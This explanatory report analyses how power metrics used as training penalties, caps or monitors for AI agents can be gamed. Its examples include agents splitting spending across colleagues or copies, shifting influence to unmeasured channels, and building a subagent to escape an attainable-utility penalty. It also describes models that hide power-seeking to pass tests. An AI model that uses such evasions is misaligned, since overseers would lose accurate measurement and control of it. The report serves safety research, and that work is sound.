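# Gaming of power metrics used as training constraints or monitoring targets

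## Power metrics, their uses, and what counts as gaming them

A power metric is a numerical measure of how much an AI system can change the world or how much power it leaves to people. Researchers and developers use or propose these metrics to reduce a system's reward during training, to limit what it may do, and to flag when overseers should look more closely. In each case, someone benefits when the number stays low, but a low number does not always mean the system has little power.

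Suppose a language model agent that orders office supplies has a spending cap of $100 a day and needs $400 of equipment for a task. It buys $100 worth and asks three colleagues to each put another $100 on a company card. The agent's own recorded spending is $100, which is within the cap, but all $400 of equipment arrives. This example is invented, but similar caps exist. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, documents a `max_cost` setting for agents. Crossing the limit stops the run, but a new session starts with a fresh budget, so ten sessions with a $0.50 limit can cost $5 in total.

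In this report, power is an agent's capacity to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whether or not the agent uses it. Influence is power in use, meaning the difference the agent's actions make to what happens.

### The main families of metric

The simplest formal building block is attainable utility, which is how much of a given reward an agent could obtain if it set out to maximise that reward. A state s describes the agent's situation, a reward function R gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. Then:

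V(s, R) = the largest expected value, over all ways of acting, of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a red room. If it stands one step outside the room and the discount factor γ is 0.9, its attainable utility is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Permanently locking the door reduces this to 0.

One goal says little about power in general, so Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, averaged over many. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is:

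POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot affect, and the fraction stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state collects R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R and multiplying by the fraction leaves R, which averages 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there gets the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3. With n such states, the average is n/(n + 1).

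Empowerment does without goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as a channel capacity, the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about what its sensors later register:

Empowerment(s) = the maximum, over all probabilities of choosing each action, of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ the later sensor reading, and I their mutual information, meaning how much one learns about either by observing the other. If each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. In Salge and colleagues' example maze, the agent can step in four directions or stay put. After one move it can end up in any of five cells if it starts on open floor (about 2.3 bits), but only two if it starts in a dead end (1 bit).

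An agent's measured empowerment depends on the choice of sensor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the sensor in its formula as a matrix that selects which parts of the future count. An overseer who uses empowerment as a metric also has to choose which parts to count. If the overseer includes the company's files but leaves out what its staff do after reading their mail, an agent could write to thousands of people and score zero bits for it.

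Security engineers work with something cruder, a weighted count of permissions:

Score = the sum of w(x) over every permission x that the agent holds above its baseline

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) suggests weights of 1 for read access, 3 for write access and 9 for administrative access, which allows changes to settings or permissions. An agent that can read four code repositories and write to a fifth scores 7, while one that can administer a single repository scores 9. The weights deliberately ignore confidentiality, so read access to payroll scores the same as read access to a lunch menu. *AuthorityLens* (2026) counts outcomes instead of tools, using a catalogue of 599 protected outcomes such as changing a file or granting access. This should prevent one easy form of gaming, in which an agent lowers its score by replacing a strong tool with two weak ones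 that together have the same effect. Counts of money or computing time work like permission counts, with the unit as the weight.

The last family looks at the people around the system. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, set out a measure that Heitzig and Potham had derived from axioms:

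Human power(s) = log₂ of the sum, over candidate goals g, of C(s, g)^ζ

This metric sums C(s, g)^ζ over a person's possible goals and takes the base-2 logarithm. C(s, g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g from state s if they pursued it, discounted for delay, and ζ is an exponent above 1 that favours reliable success. With ζ = 2 and four possible goals, a person has 2 bits of power if all four are certain when pursued, and 1 bit if two are certain and two are impossible. If each goal has a 50% chance of success, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so the person has 0 bits. A high value is the desirable one for this metric, so gaming it means pushing it up.

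### Power held and influence exercised

Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures an agent's ability to change its future, whether or not the agent uses that ability. Attainable utility and POWER share that property, as does the permission count in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, which measures the authority an agent holds and deliberately does not score each access.

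Other metrics, such as the spending ledger, effective empowerment and behavioural tests, record what an agent did. Effective empowerment uses the same information measure as empowerment, but calculates it for the agent's actual behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies it to systems built on language models. In one behavioural test, *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put leading language models in charge of a simulated Linux system and scored them on five kinds of power-seeking, including resource acquisition and concealment. After correction for scoring bias, the models' rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 percent.

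An agent with administrator rights over a company's servers might spend a month reading one log file. Its permission score would stay at 9 all month, but a record of its actions would show almost nothing. An agent that holds back until a test ends therefore scores low on exercised influence but keeps all its power. Azarm and Wei's instrument caught every case in which they explicitly told a model to seek power, so the low rates probably describe what the models did in that sandbox. They don't measure what the models could have done with the same access.

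Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that information-based metrics of exercised influence measure the variation in an agent's actions that reaches the world, not the actions themselves. An agent with one goal and one fixed plan scores zero bits because its actions don't vary, even if the plan reorganises a whole company.

Potential power avoids both problems but is usually hard to compute. POWER requires finding the agent's best course of action for each of many goals, which is feasible in a small grid but very hard elsewhere.

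### Penalties, thresholds and monitors

A penalty is a term that lowers the training reward as the metric rises: reward = task reward − λ × metric, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every update applies selection pressure, because training reinforces whatever lowers the metric with the least loss of task reward. An agent usually loses some task reward by giving up real power, but it may lose none by lowering only the metric's reading. The best-studied example is attainable utility preservation, which Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes as penalising an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of auxiliary tasks. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reviews a similar approach that can work outside training, in which access schemes charge more for riskier permissions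 so that users prefer cheaper, less powerful ones.

A threshold is a value of the metric above which the system blocks an action or a review begins. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a threshold in its simplest model, in which a regulator admits only states on one side of a cut-off, and notes that the cut-off alone creates selection pressure. That pressure is concentrated at the threshold. An agent under a cap of 100 gains nothing by lowering its score from 60 to 20, but it has reason to redesign a plan that would score 101, and a capable planner can do this at run time with no further training. For human power, the threshold is a minimum. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) considers requiring that aggregate human power never fall below its starting value, but cautions that this rule may be impossible to satisfy.

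A monitor is a measurement that overseers read but that is kept out of the training reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer one for deployed systems, which they call "a measurement, not a training signal". It uses two statistics calculated from usage logs: how often people attain the goal they pursue, and how many goals an interaction satisfies, intended or not.

A monitor puts pressure on the system only when somebody acts on its readings, and developers do. Suppose nine in ten training runs produce a power-seeking model, and the monitor catches nine in ten of those and never flags a harmless model. Out of 100 runs, 10 harmless models and 9 power-seeking ones pass. Developers who retrain from scratch until a model passes will end up with a power-seeking one 47 percent of the time, even though the monitor classifies 91 of the 100 models correctly. The numbers are made up, but they show that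 repeated tries and a stopping rule are enough to create selection pressure, even without a penalty term in training.

### Goodhart's law and the definition of gaming

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that cause such collapses, and each has a version that applies to power metrics.

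In the regressional variant, the metric equals the true quantity plus noise, so selecting agents with extreme readings also selects for extreme noise. If true power and noise both follow bell curves with the same spread across a batch of candidate agents, an agent that scores 10 points below average is expected to have only 5 points less power than average. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can avoid this.

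In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Among typical office agents, fewer permissions probably means less power. But once the count falls so low that an agent can only send messages, its effect on the firm depends on how well it persuades people, which the count doesn't measure.

In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship between the metric and the power it is meant to measure. For example, an IT department might move an agent's permissions to a shared service account that carries out the agent's requests. The agent's power score falls, but the agent can still do everything it could before.

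The adversarial variant requires a second party with different aims. For example, an agent under a permission cap might set up a helper agent, whose permissions count toward the helper's score rather than the first agent's. The traditional example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras, though Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as possibly apocryphal.

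Gaming here means behaviour that improves a metric's reading without a matching change in the power it is meant to measure, and that training or another form of selection favours because it improves the reading. It does not require an intention to deceive. Displacement is gaming that moves influence from channels the metric covers to channels it does not.

In the earlier example of the $100 cap, an agent that repairs old equipment and buys less has really reduced its influence. If the ledger drops every invoice that arrives after midnight, the reading is wrong, but nobody's behaviour caused the error and the cap did not encourage it. Writing to the three colleagues looks like gaming, but that depends on what the agent did without the cap. It may have asked one colleague to place orders just as often before the cap existed, perhaps because she gets a better price from the supplier. A rise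 in such requests after the cap is introduced, or a fall after it is lifted, would show gaming. A study that observes the agent only under the cap can't distinguish gaming from habit.

The same care applies to the 9 models that the monitor missed. A second round of testing will catch most of them if they passed by luck, but they'll pass again if they passed because they seek power in ways the test does not cover.

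### Metrics that are wrong before anyone games them

Goodhart's law assumes that a measure tracks its target until optimization pressure breaks the link. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that formal measures of power tracked the relevant target to begin with. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, the best course of action keeps options open and avoids shutdown. Thorstad accepts the proofs but objects that having more power in their sense means only being better placed to achieve one's goals, whatever those are. An agent that regards shutdown as the best outcome can therefore "seek power" by shutting itself down, without anyone else losing anything.

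He also proposes a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, and is one step from all the others. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. An agent in Dreamland will never affect anyone again, but its POWER is high. If Dreamland has 100 states and the agent can also stay where it is, the earlier formula gives a POWER of 100/101, or about 0.99, compared with 2/3 for the agent with two real rooms to choose from.

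Thorstad wants to weaken an argument for existential risk from AI and does not discuss metrics as penalties, but the lesson applies to them too. Turner and colleagues themselves observe that POWER is so sensitive to the choice of reward distribution that a distribution rewarding only the shutdown state gives that state the maximum POWER. One could answer Thorstad by averaging only over goals that involve the outside world. That seems to me a sound repair in principle, but the metric's validity would then depend mostly on whoever chooses the goals.

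Empowerment can also fail to track power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with a person who has four possible goals, a board of seven switches and three time steps. One assistant leaves the switches free but blocks every route to the goals, and the person's empowerment is 9 bits. Another freezes the switches and opens the routes, so the person is certain to reach whichever goal they pursue, but their empowerment is about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised the metric would choose the useless switches. The fault lies in the designer's formula, not in any evasion of it, and a penalty or cap built on that formula would misfire in the same way. Evidence of gaming therefore has to include evidence that the metric tracked power before it was used as a constraint or target.

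### The claim in its plainest form

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider addressing power-seeking by watching for it and giving negative feedback. They object that power-seeking often leads to useful outcomes, which training rewards. Feedback that punishes only the power-seeking that supervisors notice could therefore end up rewarding power-seeking that is discreet or happens where nobody watches closely. They add that supervisors would struggle to tell a better-behaved system from one that had learned which unwanted behaviours go unnoticed.

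The position paper makes this argument without testing it on a power metric, and the examples it cites are indirect. In one, human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to grasp it. This shows that training can favour appearing to succeed over succeeding on an ordinary task. Whether the same happens when the penalised quantity is power depends on how easily an agent can lower the measured value while keeping its power.

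Three ways of gaming a power metric seem easy. An agent can act through channels that the metric does not count, as when the office agent trades favours with a supplier instead of paying. It can spread its influence over many instances, which are running copies of a model that each have their own context and task. Four copies with separate $100 caps can buy the $400 of equipment without any of them exceeding its cap. The agent can also work through people, such as the three colleagues with company cards, whose purchases appear in the accounts as their own decisions.

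## What formal models of penalised proxies predict

Economists and computer scientists have proved general results about how an optimising agent behaves when its reward or penalty depends on an imperfect measure. None of these results was developed for power metrics, so they are indirect evidence, and some of their assumptions fit power badly.

### An agent with two channels

Take an agent that can influence the world in two ways. The metric records one of them, such as spending from the agent's own account, and misses the other, such as asking colleagues to spend. Call the amounts m and u, and their total S = m + u. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose the agent picks m and u to maximise

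12S − S²/2 − m²/2 − u² − λm

The first two terms are what influence is worth to the agent, with each extra unit worth less than the one before. The next two are what the agent loses by using each channel, and for the same amount of use the loss is twice as large in the unmeasured channel. The last term is the penalty. At the agent's best choice, a small change in either channel gains it nothing, so 12 − S − m − λ = 0 and 12 − S − 2u = 0. The second equation rearranges to u = 4 − m/3.

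The last two columns below count each measured unit as 1 unit of harm and each unmeasured unit as either 2 or 5.

| Penalty λ | Measured m | Unmeasured u | Total S | Harm, u counts 2 | Harm, u counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 8.6 | 18.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

A penalty of 8 cuts the reading from 4.8 to zero, but total influence falls by only 3.2, from 7.2 to 4, because the other 1.6 units move to the unmeasured channel. Each measured unit the penalty removes adds a third of an unmeasured one, so the penalty raises total harm if an unmeasured unit is more than three times as harmful as a measured one.

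Replacing the penalty with a threshold doesn't help. A hard cap of m = 1.8 gives u = 3.4, the same value that the penalty of 5 gives, because u depends only on how much measured influence the agent has left.

The factor of three comes from the cost term for the unmeasured channel, u². A spending penalty achieves less when the agent can work through colleagues more easily. If the cost term is u²/8, for example, the agent starts with m = 2 and u = 8, and a penalty that removes all measured influence raises u to 9.6. Total influence falls only from 10 to 9.6, and the penalty does net harm if an unmeasured unit is more than 1.25 times as harmful as a measured one.

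These results hold only if the channels are substitutes. They are substitutes here because both add to the same total, so having less of one makes adding to the other more valuable. Suppose instead that the agent uses spending to get equipment and persuasion to schedule meetings, and each has its own diminishing returns (m²/2 + u²/2 in place of S²/2). Then u stays at 4 whatever the penalty, and no influence shifts to the unmeasured channel. If the channels are complements, as when an agent needs a paid account to reach anyone it might persuade, penalising measured influence also reduces unmeasured influence.

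### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a classic of labour economics, covers the general version of this example. It considers an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Its running case is a school that pays teachers by test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher with limited attention may shift it toward what the tests cover.

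In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to give each task, at a personal cost, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of measured output. If only the first of two tasks is measurable, and the measurement is exact, the best rate is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more of each task. C₁₂ is how much the marginal cost of one task rises as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. A positive C₁₂ makes the tasks substitutes in the usual sense, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) also uses.

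The formula applies to power if the two "tasks" are measured and unmeasured influence, both of which the overseer wants less of. In the example above, counting the agent's gains from influence as negative costs, C₁₂ is 1 and C₂₂ is 3. If a measured unit does 1 unit of harm and an unmeasured unit does w, the formula gives a best penalty of 1 − w/3. The penalty is zero at w = 3, and above that the overseer should reward the agent for using the measured channel. Holmstrom and Milgrom note the reverse case, in which an employer should penalise a task that it values. Their formula also counts the worker's own gains as a benefit. An overseer who gives an AI agent's gains no weight would set a higher penalty when w is below 3, but the penalty would still reach zero at w = 3.

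A starker result comes from a model of a homeowner hiring a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The contractor will work a certain amount without extra pay and doesn't mind how that effort is divided. Under these assumptions, the best contract is a flat fee, which leaves the contractor willing to divide the effort as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, would lead the contractor to put all of the effort into speed.

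An AI agent might be similarly indifferent between placing an order itself and asking a colleague to do it. If so, it would follow an instruction to use its own account as long as there was no penalty, but even a tiny penalty on its recorded spending would give it a reason to go through the colleague. So a penalty can create a preference for hidden influence. An agent that already prefers to place the order itself, perhaps because it is faster, would switch only if the penalty were larger.

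Some evidence from human organisations supports the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of the electronics industry in which the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople, instead of using independent agents on commission, was how hard it thought individual sales were to measure. This fits the prediction that incentives are weaker when performance is harder to measure, but evidence about how firms hire is not direct evidence about software under a penalty.

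*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result to AI, on the grounds that the performance metric's structure is unusually transparent there. The result is harder to apply to power for two reasons. First, the employer in the model knows which tasks exist and how they interact in the worker's costs, whereas nobody has a full list of the ways an agent can influence people or an estimate of C₁₂ for any pair of them. Second, the model's list of tasks is fixed, whereas an agent that can write software or recruit helpers can add new channels of influence, which the metric will tend not to cover.

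### When unmeasured influence costs the agent nothing

In the two-channel example, unmeasured influence stops at 4 because increasing it has a downside for the agent. The robot in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) faces no such downside. The model describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values, such as the revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being of a content feed. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one requires less of another. The robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

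If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

For a power metric, the attributes might be the office agent's output, people's control over company spending and people's control over their own purchasing decisions. A reward that counts output and penalises recorded spending covers the first two. The theorem then predicts that the agent will completely erode people's control over their own decisions, as long as each further loss slightly increases output or reduces recorded spending. This is much worse than the 4 units predicted in the earlier example, entirely because the two models make different assumptions about the effort involved.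 Persuading a colleague takes a real agent time and computing steps, and may fail, so I expect the truth to be closer to the milder model unless persuasion becomes very easy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which such optimisation eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the result covers only what would happen if the omitted attribute's lower limit were low enough. In his example, someone values happiness x and beauty y equally, resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy lowers total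 value from 6 to about 4.25 when the starting point is (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 when the starting point is (2, 2). The condition is too strong because it excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, although proxies can fail on such scales too.

Neth's objection matters for power because people cannot have less than no control, so every channel has a floor, though some floors are much worse than others. An agent that steers all the money colleagues can spend without approval does limited damage if each person's limit is $100. But if the omitted attribute is the overseers' ability to change the metric, nobody can correct the agent once that attribute reaches its floor.

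One of the two solutions the same paper describes is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. It can then safely maximise the proxy, because any gain on the proxy is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to ensure for a large and unknown set of attributes. It is especially hard for power metrics, because an overseer who could verify that all the omitted channels were unchanged would already have a complete power metric.

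The other solution is for the person to keep updating the proxy as the world changes. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly relative to the updates, and does not hinder the person's ability to adjust the proxy. An overseer may be able to assume the last condition for an ordinary content recommender, but assuming it when the proxy is a power metric presupposes much of what the metric is meant to ensure.

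### Whether a better metric would be safe

A 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues limits what adding the missing channels to the metric can achieve. A proxy reward is hackable if some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result: no non-trivial proxy reward is guaranteed to be unhackable, whatever the environment and the true reward.

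Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. They describe a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its expected reward is the sum of those frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action and state. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of possible frequencies, and policies further in that direction have higher expected reward. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, moving in some third direction raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. For example, a walker who wants to go north-east but is paid for going north can step west-north-west, earn a little, and end up further from the goal. Such steps are ruled out only if the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

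The argument applies only if the agent can vary its behaviour in every direction. An agent that can only run a script or stop and ask lacks that freedom, and a crude permission count may rank its two options correctly. An agent with a shell, a browser and an email account has far more freedom. The metric must also work as a reward for individual steps. A permission count or POWER qualifies because each assigns a number to a state in a fixed environment. The result doesn't directly cover effective empowerment, which depends on the variety in the agent's whole pattern of behaviour.

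Training won't necessarily exploit a hackable metric. Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and blended the two into ten proxies at increasing distances from the true one. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

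Their explanation for the turning point is again geometric. At first the policy can move freely, and a step that improves the proxy usually improves the true reward too, provided the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Eventually the policy hits a limit, for example because it already never takes some action. Further steps have to run along that limit, where improving the proxy may lower the true reward. A permission penalty could plausibly behave like this. An agent would first drop permissions it doesn't use, which reduces its power without hindering its work. After that, it could lower its score only by giving up permissions it needs or by getting someone else to hold them. The two-channel example has no such turning point, because its exchange rate is always one third, so the penalty either helps throughout or hurts throughout.

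The 19.3 percent figure is not a forecast for power metrics. A designer would choose a metric carefully rather than at random, which should make failure rarer, but a capable agent has many more ways around a metric than a policy on a grid of at most 14 by 14 squares.

### Rare but large errors

A developer can also get a lower power reading without changing any agent, by producing many candidates and keeping those that score lowest. If the metric's errors follow a bell curve, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional variant, this selects for less power. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that this result depends on how often very large errors occur.

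These models treat a measure as the sum of the true goal and an independent error. Whether the measure still tracks the goal among the highest scorers depends on how the error is distributed. If the error follows a bell curve, the correlation among top scorers fades, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative, and selecting harder makes the outcome worse.

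With a power metric, the goal is low power, so the dangerous errors are the ones that understate power. Imagine 1,000 candidate agents whose power follows a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The metric is exact for 990 of them but understates the power of each of the other ten by 40 units. Keeping the 100 lowest scorers brings average power down to about 44. Keeping only the ten lowest brings it back up to about 53, because the metric misjudged most of those ten. The error in this invented example is simpler than a power law, but the mechanism is the same.

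Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, the smallest share that a measure can safely select is about the top 49 percent if its correlation with the goal is 0.9. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Their assumption that the error is independent of the goal fails for most power metrics. A permission score can't go below zero, so on a common scale, an agent with 3 units of power can be understated by at most 3. The largest understatements must therefore occur among the most powerful agents. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and find that selecting harder on the measure can either improve or worsen the goal. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, selection keeps improving the goal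 even as the correlation between the measure and the goal falls to zero. In their heavy-tailed example, where large errors go with bad values of the goal, harder selection drives the goal to its minimum. It does so faster when the tail is lighter, so a moderate tail doesn't guarantee safety if the large errors occur for agents with bad values of the goal.

The heavy-tailed case looks more like a metric that misses hidden power. However, both papers study selection as the measure approaches its extreme, often without any limit, whereas a power reading can't go below zero. Once many agents score zero, the metric can't distinguish between them, and the developer is left with some mixture of harmless agents and agents whose power is entirely hidden.

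*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a much stronger conclusion about general-purpose AI, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and that the harmful case is plausibly the default. The first claim seems right for power metrics as long as the omitted channels are unknown. The second goes beyond the theorems, which leave open whether a given metric's errors are the harmful kind. It also fits poorly with Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, four-fifths of which showed no drop.

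### Selecting against visible influence-seeking

Errors may also be deliberate, if some candidates behave well because they are being tested. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, makes this argument about an AI's motivations. It compares "reward-seekers", which want a high score on the current task, with "influence-seekers", which want their behaviour to survive into deployment. "Influence" here means influence over what the deployed AI does, which is narrower than influence over the world, though according to the essay, influence-seekers might take long-term power if they had the chance.

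Developers can expose a reward-seeker with what the essay calls an honest test, in which they give the AI full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container and watch what it does. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers may then decline to deploy it. An influence-seeker would avoid this, because it would lose the deployment if developers noticed. If developers keep discarding or retraining the models that fail, they may end up with models that pass for the wrong reason.

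Discarding agents and retraining them have different effects, though. Suppose that out of 100 candidate agents, 60 seek power visibly, 10 seek it without showing it and 30 are harmless. Discarding the visible power-seekers leaves 40 agents, 10 of them hidden power-seekers. The hidden power-seekers' share rises from 10 to 25 percent, but their number stays the same, and the chance that an agent picked at random seeks power falls from 70 to 25 percent. If developers instead retrain the 60, and a quarter of them learn to hide their power-seeking while the rest become harmless, the number of hidden power-seekers rises from 10 to 25. Filtering alone can make developers overconfident, but hidden power-seeking rises above its initial level only with retraining or with new candidates shaped by earlier failures.

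The argument therefore assumes that training can produce motivations aimed at being selected, and that selection is strong enough to favour them over cruder ones. It also assumes that developers select against warning signs until the signs disappear. The essay says competition could push developers to do this, but that a developer outside a race could avoid it without exceptional difficulty. It reports no experiment that produces an influence-seeker, and says such motivations are far from certain to arise. One reason it gives is inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training. A well-intentioned model can then score about as well as a scheming one, so selection favours the schemer less.

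## A penalty on attainable utility and the agents that escape it

Nearly all analysis of attainable utility preservation (AUP) concerns toy worlds, in which a robot moves around a grid and a reader can calculate every quantity by hand.

### The formula

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will sometimes give an agent the wrong reward function and want to correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed the equipment it needs to pursue the right goal. Nobody knows that goal in advance, so attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes the agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary rewards, which the designer can pick at random.

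Let Q(s, a, R) be the attainable utility of a reward R if the agent takes action a in state s and then does its best to maximise R. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. With R as the task reward and R₁, R₂ and so on as the auxiliary rewards:

Penalty(s, a) = the sum over i of |Q(s, a, Rᵢ) − Q(s, ∅, Rᵢ)|

Scale(s) = the sum over i of Q(s, ∅, Rᵢ)

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

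Suppose that after a step of inaction the agent could attain 4 of one auxiliary reward and 6 of another, and that pushing a crate into a corner would change these to 5 and 4. The penalty is 1 + 2 = 3 and the scale is 4 + 6 = 10, so with λ at 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, the push lowers the agent's reward by about 0.2. Dividing by the scale keeps λ meaningful whether the auxiliary rewards are large or small. An action that ends the episode reduces both attainable amounts to zero, so it lowers the agent's reward by exactly λ.

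Random goals can stand in for the right one because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, a broken robot can't pursue any goal. In the paper's small grids, five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

The absolute value means that gains in ability are penalized as much as losses. Turner and colleagues penalize gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. If an agent is about to be switched off, hiding from its operators greatly increases what it could attain compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize that increase.

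### Two versions of doing nothing

The formula compares each action with doing nothing for one step, which Turner and colleagues call the stepwise inaction baseline. The main alternative, the inaction baseline, compares the current state with the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing since the episode began.

The whole-episode comparison can encourage pointless behaviour. Suppose a robot earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. In the comparison world the vase is broken, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays intact. The robot does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. The one-step comparison penalises the rescue only once, because afterwards the vase is also intact in the world where the robot does nothing.

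But the one-step comparison can understate effects that take time. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. At a discount of 0.9, its attainable utility is 10 if it disables the switch now and 9 if it waits, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 10. To fix this, Turner and colleagues compare the two branches after several further steps of inaction.

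On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan raised another difficulty, using an example from work by Victoria Krakovna. An agent opens a door on its way out of a house, and the wind will now blow in and break a vase. Closing the door would save the vase, but the agent would be penalized for it because it is a change relative to doing nothing from that moment on. Turner answered that the one-step comparison is meant to let the world respond to the agent, as when people object and step in, but that it can't distinguish people's responses from the wind. He had no clean way to separate them.

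### The robot that stays at home

The best-known way around AUP comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) and uses a subagent, which is a second agent that the first one builds or sets in motion. In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button, which is 9 steps away along a short corridor. The only auxiliary reward is 1, given the first time any robot steps on a red button. The robot starts 8 steps from the red button, so with a discount of 0.9 its attainable utility for that reward is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

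The red button represents power. In an earlier version, a robot could reach it only by learning to teleport, so getting closer to pressing it meant becoming more powerful.

First suppose the penalty uses the whole-episode baseline, counts only gains and has no scale term. If the robot walks to a point 3 steps from the red button, its attainable utility rises to 0.73, and it receives a penalty of 0.30 for that step. The short corridor passes beside the red button. With a penalty weight of 1, and the same discount on penalties as on rewards, the robot's penalties total about 0.99 by the time it is next to the button, more than the 0.39 that the blue button is worth to it. The penalty therefore works as intended in this case, and the robot takes a winding 28-step route that never brings it closer to the red button than where it started.

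But there are robot parts near the start. The first robot assembles a second one, programs it to walk down the short corridor to the blue button, and stays where it is. When the second robot is one step from the red button, its attainable utility would be 0.9. But the penalty depends on what the first robot could attain. That robot is still 8 steps away, so its attainable utility stays at 0.43 and it incurs no penalty. If building the second robot takes 10 turns, the blue button is worth 0.9¹⁹, or 0.14, compared with 0.05 by the winding route.

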